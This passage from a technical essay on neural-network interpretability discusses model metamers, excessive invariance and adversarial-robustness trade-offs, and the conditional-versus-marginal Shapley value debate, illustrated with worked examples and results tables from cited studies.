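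This second check has no fixed ε. A distance of 0.1, the threshold for the small transformers, corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels and, for two zero-mean activation vectors of equal length, a correlation of 0.995. In the published reviews of the 2019 paper (NeurIPS, 2019), one reviewer complained that some correlations were only 0.9, which would mean a distance of about 0.45. Matching also seemed harder at deeper stages, so poor matches might explain part of the result. The 2023 study largely resolves this concern, because correlations were generally close to 1 and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

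### What people recognised

The image experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as dogs, chairs and airplanes. Participants saw a photograph or a metamer for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people were right about 89% of the time on natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

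In the sound experiments, people heard two seconds of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 words. With natural speech in the laboratory, they got about 86% right, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The 2023 results come from 270 participants in twelve image experiments and 120 in six sound experiments. No participant received two versions of the same photograph or recording.

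Feather and colleagues began with ten image networks, including several trained on very large datasets, and two sound networks. For every network, people recognised fewer metamers from late stages than from early ones. For most networks, early-stage metamers were fully recognisable to people, but they also closely resembled the originals. Many late-stage metamers looked or sounded like noise. At the last stages of the image networks, people did little better than guessing, and their mistakes had no detectable pattern. The networks recognised the metamers as well as the originals.

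In the classic test for metamers, people try to tell two stimuli apart. Feather and colleagues tested only whether people could name the object or word. This test is fairer, because training a network only to name objects doesn't require it to preserve everything else that people notice. But it is easy to pass for the wrong reason, since a network that merely copied its input would have only near-copies of the original as metamers.

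### Changing how the network learns

Feather and colleagues then changed the networks to see whether their metamers would become more recognisable.

| Change to an image network | Late-stage metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without category labels | Still close to chance |
| Training on pictures with altered textures | No more recognisable than before |
| Adversarial training | More recognisable, but less so than photographs |
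| Blurring before each reduction in resolution | Little change at the last stages, large improvement at middle ones |

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most disrupts the network's answer, and the network learns to give the altered image its original label. Every version that Feather and colleagues tried on image networks produced more recognisable metamers. Random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. Adversarial training also helped with sound in most cases, especially when the researchers altered the cochleagram, a representation modelled on the output of the inner ear, instead of the waveform.

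A network's resistance to small changes does not seem to fully explain how recognisable its metamers are. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. In another comparison, one modified version of the image classifier AlexNet blurred its activations before reducing their resolution, and a second began with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two resisted adversarial changes equally well, but people recognised far more metamers from the first.

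### Recognition by other networks

Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. They recognised more of the metamers from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of image networks, the metamers people recognised best were also those other networks recognised best. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that the task requires it to ignore and others that only it ignores.

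One of the 2019 reviewers wondered whether people are peculiar in the same way. If we could build a stimulus to match the activity in one person's brain, other people might not recognise it either. The metamers would reflect something common to all recognition systems, instead of a difference between networks and people. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to the networks made their metamers easier for other networks to recognise, so strong peculiarities are avoidable. But this doesn't show that human brains avoid them. A direct test would require the kind of access to a brain that researchers have to a network. *MAME* (2025) describes a search for metamers that uses people's perceptual judgements as feedback, which may avoid the need for such access.

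More recent work supports the idea that individual networks have peculiarities. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) confirmed that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. They then adjusted each image to match four convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image), switching to the next network every ten steps. These late-stage metamers were recognisable, but those for four ordinary vision transformers were not.

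An image that matches four networks lies in all four preimages, so it can't differ from the original in a way that only one of the networks ignores. This explains why the combined metamers look better, but it doesn't change what any single network encodes. Lukas and colleagues also used other networks instead of people to measure recognition. This is reasonable given the close agreement between people and networks in the 2023 study, though that study tested metamers of one network at a time.

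### Two readings of an unrecognisable metamer

Suppose an image that looks like television static produces the same late-stage activation as a photograph of a dog. One reading is that the late stage doesn't encode what people see in the photograph, because they see no dog in the static. Another is that the late stage does encode the dog among natural images, and the response to static is irrelevant because the network never had to learn what to do with it.

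Under the preimage definition, both readings can be correct because they are about different input spaces. Similarly, the activation in the worked example encodes c = 1 among the four inputs with n = 0 but not among all eight.

The readings suggest different predictions about other experiments. If late stages respond to something other than what people see, networks should make mistakes on unusual images that people recognise easily, and those with the least recognisable metamers should make the most. If the problem is limited to inputs unlike the training data, different networks should respond similarly to one another on photographs but differently on static. Restricting the search to natural-looking images should then make the metamers recognisable.

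Other networks fail to recognise one network's metamers, which favours the second reading. Feather and colleagues point out that current networks have so many parameters that many different functions fit the training data equally well. Training therefore does little to determine how a network responds to static, so we should expect different networks to respond to it differently.

Results on unusual but recognisable images also do not support the first reading. Feather and colleagues compared 26 networks on two collections of these images, which included silhouettes, line drawings and distorted photographs. The correlations between accuracy and the recognisability of late-stage metamers were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was significant. The recognisability of a network's metamers is therefore a poor predictor of how accurately it will classify images such as line drawings.

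When the researchers added a preference for smooth images to the search, AlexNet's metamers became more recognisable, but not as recognisable as those from an adversarially trained version. This is only a weak test of the second reading, because a smooth image need not look like a photograph. The strongest preference they tried also made it harder to match the activations, and only 2 of 400 metamers passed the checks at AlexNet's first stage.

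Feather and colleagues reasonably object to such preferences in principle, because the search could then make metamers look natural even when matching the network's activations doesn't require it. If the search could produce only pictures of animals, every metamer would look like an animal, whatever the network encoded.

However, the second reading is too easy to satisfy if X is a large collection of photographs. The metamers matched their originals better than random pairs of natural images matched each other, so a preimage with a similarly strict threshold would contain few photographs besides the query. The activation would then seem to encode nearly everything in the photograph, including details unrelated to the dog. The same problem arose with unrelated texts in GPT-2. A better test would use images that people can recognise and that differ from the query in a controlled way.

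### Changes of meaning that leave the answer the same

An adversarial example usually means an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, although the network changes its answer. Local sensitivity, which Fisher information measures, is one way to describe this failure. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse, where the image's content changes but the network's response stays the same.

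Their definition uses an oracle, a person or other authority who supplies the correct label. A change to an image is semantic if the oracle's label changes and a nuisance if it doesn't. A network can therefore fail by responding to a nuisance change or by not responding to a semantic one.

Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards to find failures of the second kind. It outputs as many numbers as the image contains. For photographs, 1,000 of these are category scores, and the rest play no part in the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards to produce an image.

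The new image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same category scores as the first. The classifier's error rate on ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, close to those of the standard classifiers VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%). A gradient search produced the same effect in ResNet152, an ordinary classifier that can't run backwards, although the scores matched only approximately.

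These images look almost natural, so excluding static from X is not enough to show that the scores encode the object. A defender of the second reading could still answer that the images are not photographs and may contain patterns that real photographs lack.

The result also depends on the activation site. Only one image produces each complete output of the reversible network, so that output encodes everything about the image. Only the scores fail to encode the object. Jacobsen and colleagues trained another classifier on the numbers that the network didn't use, and it did better than the original classifier. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains might likewise keep most information while separating what matters for a task from the rest, such as a word from the speaker's voice.

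Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. They tested this with handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In one version, they marked each training image with a single pixel whose location revealed the digit. In another, they gave each digit its own background texture. They then removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random, and measured how often the networks were wrong.

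| Network and training | Errors without the pixel | Errors with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, usual objective | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Reversible network, usual objective | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Reversible network, new objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three had made almost no mistakes in training. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, so the ResNet had learned very little about the digits when the textures identified them. The new objective discourages the network from leaving information about the digit in the numbers it doesn't use. It reduced the reversible network's error rate by about 22 percentage points when the pixel was removed and 14 when the textures were random, but many errors remained.

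This is better evidence for the first reading than static is. Without the extra pixel, the test images are ordinary handwritten digits that anyone can read. On the training images, the pixel and the digit always agree, so a preimage drawn from them can't show which of the two the network uses. But the experiment doesn't show how often classifiers rely on such shortcuts, because photographs rarely contain a clue as reliable as the planted pixel.

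### Resisting one kind of change at the expense of the other

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes up to a chosen size, assuming that such changes never alter what an image shows. But the numerical size of a change to the pixels is a poor guide to whether it changes the content. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change no larger in Euclidean distance than random noise that people can't see.

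If a network ignores all changes to an image up to a certain size, and a smaller change is enough to make people read a 3 as a 5, the network will still classify the changed image as a 3. If it ignores only changes too small to alter what people read, larger ones that don't affect how people read the digit may still change its classification. Avoiding both errors requires a measure of size that always ranks harmless changes below meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because we could use it to label any image correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

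They demonstrated the conflict on MNIST by altering digits to make people read them differently. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm found the most similar image of another digit, after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it. The algorithm changed either a few pixels by any amount, about 25 on average, or any number of pixels by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. When 40 people labelled the results, at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 55 of the images with a few changed pixels, 21 of those with the 0.3 limit and 37 of those with the 0.4 limit.

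The table covers only images that people read as a new digit. It gives the percentage for which each network agreed with them.

| Network | A few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained to ignore changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained to ignore changes of Euclidean size up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

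The image counts are small, especially with the 0.3 limit, but both adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary one in every column. A network trained less strongly, to ignore changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, also did worse than an ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more.

Other researchers had proved that another network would correctly label at least 87% of test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but the same thing happened to it. On 100 images that the algorithm altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it defines the original label as correct even when the image has become a different digit.

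Tramèr and colleagues measured a network's final answer after small changes to a digit, while Feather and colleagues' metamers matched all the activations at a stage and could be any distance from the original photograph. Feather and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had more recognisable metamers. This seems to conflict with Tramèr and colleagues' results, but the difference in what they measured may explain why. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training made it harder to find two images with different content but similar category scores. They consider this compatible with their findings, because a network can give two images the same answer but different scores. They expect their findings to extend to photographs, but only once researchers can train networks to ignore much larger changes.

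Tramèr and colleagues count a failure only if people can still name what the altered image shows. By this standard, answering "3" to a digit that people now read as 5 is a mistake, but calling static a dog isn't, because static has no correct label. This restriction is sensible for judging whether a network's answers can be trusted. Finding out exactly what an activation depends on would still require testing static, since a network may respond to patterns in it that people can't name.

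## Credit for an input feature that the model ignores

The disagreement over whether it matters how a network responds to static also arises with Shapley values, a popular way of dividing the credit for a model's output among its input features. Computing them requires running the model with some features missing, and researchers disagree about what should replace those features. The problem can be stated exactly with just two features, each either 0 or 1.

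### Dividing the credit

Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 for games in which players join a team one at a time. A player's Shapley value is how much the team's earnings rise when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of players, R is one of the M! possible orders, S_R is the set of players who arrive before i, and v(S) is what the team S earns. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) lists four conditions and says only this division satisfies all four. They are that the shares add up to the total, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, players who contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each game.

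To explain a model's output, we treat the features as players and let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are known. The output could be a probability or a single activation, since the method only needs a function that returns a number. But a model can't run on part of an input, so we fill in the missing features many times and average the outputs.

The conditional method draws the missing features from inputs that share the known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It runs the model only on inputs that occur in the data. The marginal method draws the missing features from the data regardless of the known values, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. This method might combine one person's height with another person's weight. If the known and missing features are independent, the two methods give the same result.

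### A copied feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the function f(a,b) = a. In the data, b is always a copy of a, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1). The output to explain is f(1,1) = 1.

| Known features | Average output, conditional | Average output, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
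| a = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when b alone is known. Under the conditional method, a must then be 1 as well. Under the marginal method, a is still 0 half the time, so we have to run f on (0,1), an input that never occurs.

There are two orders in which the features can arrive:

| Order | Conditional: a, b | Marginal: a, b |
|---|---|---|
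| a, then b | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, 1 − 1 = 0 |
| b, then a | 1 − 1 = 0, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Average | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |

Both pairs of values add up to 0.5, the difference between the output at (1,1) and the average output. But the conditional method gives half the credit to b, which f never uses.

Janzing and colleagues explain that the condition that a player who adds nothing gets nothing applies to the game v, not to the function f. Giving b credit therefore doesn't violate the condition, though it seems to. In the conditional game, b adds something because anyone who knows b also knows a.

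### The case for independent changes

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal method is correct. The inputs of a program cause its output, so we should measure the effect of one input by setting it without changing the others. We can infer that a is 1 from observing that b is 1, but setting b to 1 doesn't change a. They distinguish the features of an object from the numbers a program receives, so we can give the program a = 0 and b = 1 even if no object has those features.

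They support this with tests on linear models, where the marginal method came closer to each feature's true contribution. But they define the true contribution as the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which is exactly what the marginal method computes for a linear model, so the tests can't show that this is the right quantity to compute.

One experiment in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), has a similar weakness. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they set up to ten features to their averages, one at a time, starting with those that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal Shapley values. But in this model, a feature's marginal value is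 the amount by which the log odds fall when it is set to its average, so ranking by marginal values was bound to lower the log odds fastest.

The test suits an applicant who wants to know which numbers the bank's model responds to. It is less useful to someone deciding what to change in real life, since a person who earns more will probably also have more savings.

Chen and colleagues think the conditional method is sometimes better than the marginal one. In another experiment, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes that the model ignored. This was useful because the researchers were using the model only to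 learn about the genes.

The marginal method also recovered more of the genes when Elastic Net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated features, replaced Lasso. Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. So the conditional method may not be the most practical choice, even for someone who wants to learn about the world.

### The case for realistic inputs

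Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the marginal method runs a model on inputs unlike those it was trained on. For handwritten digits, the method mixes pixels from different images, and the results don't look like digits. The explanation then depends on the model's output on such images, which the training data barely constrain.

We can make the problem as bad as we like in the copied-feature example. Replace f with

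g(a,b) = a + K(a − b)

where K is any number. Since a and b are always equal in the data, g gives the same outputs as f on every real input. The conditional values are therefore still 0.25 and 0.25. The marginal values are 0.5(1 + K) for a and −0.5K for b, so with K = 100 they are 50.5 and −50. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) proves a general version of this contrast. Two models that both fit the data well have similar conditional explanations, but their marginal explanations need not be similar unless the models also agree on the artificial combinations.

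Frye and colleagues show that this can hide discrimination. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the person's recorded sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the original for over 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. Its marginal value for sex was zero, but its conditional values remained similar to the original's. Other features in the data can substitute for sex, just as b can substitute for a.

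The new network no longer responds to the sex input, which is a reason to accept the marginal method's answer of zero. But an investigator looking for discrimination would usually want to know whether the predictions still depend on information about sex. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about a model that predicts mortality from features including waist circumference but not body mass index. The conditional method still gives credit to body mass index, so it can reveal that a model relies on substitutes for a feature its designers left out.

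In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated points with 20 features. In 99% of them, all the features were close to the same value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were close to one value and the other fifteen were close to the other. A program called an isolation forest identified these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation should give the first five features the most credit. The marginal method failed to give them the most credit for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. It fills in features independently, which often creates new outliers and distorts the averages. The conditional method made far fewer errors.

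This is good evidence that the marginal method can fail to explain why a point is unusual. It is weaker evidence about how the isolation forest works, because the researchers based the correct answer on how they generated the data.

The conditional method has the opposite limitation. Frye and colleagues prove that if a model predicts the true probability of each label, its conditional values depend only on the data. They also trained 1,024 models to predict whether people had used LSD, one for each subset of ten features. The gains in accuracy from adding each feature matched the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten. The conditional values therefore measure how informative each feature is about LSD use, but another model could make the same predictions while using the features differently.

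Conditional Shapley values are also hard to estimate from limited data, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds them highly sensitive to data sparsity. Suppose every person in a dataset has a unique value for each feature, such as an exact income and a customer number. Any one feature then identifies a single person, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. The customer number therefore gets as much credit as income when averaged over all orders. Preimages drawn from unrelated texts have the same problem.

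### Attempts at a compromise

Two of Janzing's co-authors later accepted part of the objection. The method in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) still sets features by intervention but excludes the model's behaviour on inputs unlike the data. In the copied-feature example, this rules out every input in which a and b differ. The only remaining input with b = 1 is (1,1), so setting b gives the same result as observing it, and each feature gets 0.25 again.

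*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the causal relations between features in the world to decide how to fill in the missing ones. If b is a copy of a, setting b doesn't change a, so a gets 0.5 and b gets 0. If a is instead a copy of b, setting b changes a too, and each feature gets 0.25. The data and the function are the same in both cases, so the credit also depends on the causal relations. This approach is sensible for someone who plans to act on the world, but it requires causal knowledge that researchers often lack.

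More recent work has not produced agreement. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) treats an explanation as invalid if it uses any input from outside the data distribution. Under this rule, if a and b are always equal in the data, we could never distinguish f(a,b) = a from f(a,b) = b, although running the model once on (0,1) would be enough. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from data and predictions alone, without running the model, and acknowledges that its explanations can only reflect the data.

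A large experiment on how people use these explanations supports neither side. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of eight kinds of Shapley value or no explanation. No kind of Shapley value reliably made their decisions more accurate, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest effects. Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. People found the explanations clearest when the method filled in each missing feature separately, ignoring all correlations.

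### When a feature can be discarded

A theorem by Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) clarifies what to test before saying that a function ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, they study the common practice of dropping a feature whose marginal Shapley values are close to zero across a dataset. (SHAP is a popular method for computing Shapley values.) They call a feature discardable over a set of inputs X if any two inputs in X that agree on all the other features have the same output.

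In the copied-feature example, if X contains only (0,0) and (1,1), we can discard either a or b, but not both. If X contains all four combinations, we can discard only b. So the claim that f ignores b but not a is true over all four combinations but false over the two that occur in real inputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's marginal value can be zero at every real input even though the function depends on it. Suppose b is still a copy of a, but the function has these outputs:

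| a | b | Output | Marginal value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

At the two real inputs, a gets no credit. But when b = 1, changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.5 to 1, so the function depends on a. We could still discard a here if we cared only about the real inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a stronger case, with data on a ring, in which the function depends on the feature even among the real inputs.

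The problem provably disappears if we check every input in the extended support, which contains every combination of values that the features take individually. A feature is discardable over this set if and only if its marginal value is zero at every input in it. Researchers can sample from the extended support by shuffling each column of the data separately.

A second theorem covers values that are small but not zero. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the average size of a feature's marginal value over the shuffled distribution is at most ε. (This ε is unrelated to the preimage threshold.) Then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the original with a mean squared error below d²ε. This guarantee is weak when there are many features. Always guessing 0.5 gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with 20 features the theorem improves on that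 bound only if ε is below about 0.0006.

The theorems settle part of the dispute in favour of Janzing and colleagues, because the marginal method can establish that a function ignores a feature, but only if we include unrealistic inputs. They don't refute Frye and colleagues' objection that behaviour on those inputs may be irrelevant. A feature that is discardable over the real inputs may fail the test only because of how the function behaves on impossible ones.

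### From outputs to activations

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the two methods by what they measure. The marginal method measures how the prediction would change if we forced a feature to a baseline value, and the conditional method measures how the expected prediction changes once we observe the feature. Both measurements also make sense for an activation in place of the prediction.

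In the first worked example, where z = c + 0.05s + n, the activation at (1,1,0) seemed to encode both c = 1 and s = 1 when X contained only that input and (0,0,0). Over those two inputs, the conditional method likewise gives c and s equal credit, 0.2625 each. The marginal method gives 0.5 to c and 0.025 to s, but it requires computing z for (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). When those same two inputs were added to X, the activation no longer encoded s.

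So if we study an activation only on natural inputs, we can learn what to infer from it in ordinary use, but when two features always occur together in those inputs, we can't tell which one produced it.

Shapley values can't replace the preimage, however, because a feature can receive credit without the activation encoding its value. Suppose z = c + n, with all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally likely, and the query has c = 1 and n = 0. The features are independent, so both methods give c a value of 0.5 and n a value of −0.5. But the input with c = 0 and n = 1 has the same activation, so z encodes only that exactly one of the two features is 1.

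The objection to impossible inputs is also weaker for some features than for others. Mixing pixels from two photographs produces unnatural images. But a researcher can change the names in a sentence independently, or reword a template so that "and" no longer follows the first name, and the result is still ordinary English. Chen and colleagues suggest redescribing inputs in terms of independent factors for this reason. When the factors are independent, the marginal method produces only realistic inputs, and both methods divide the credit in the same way.
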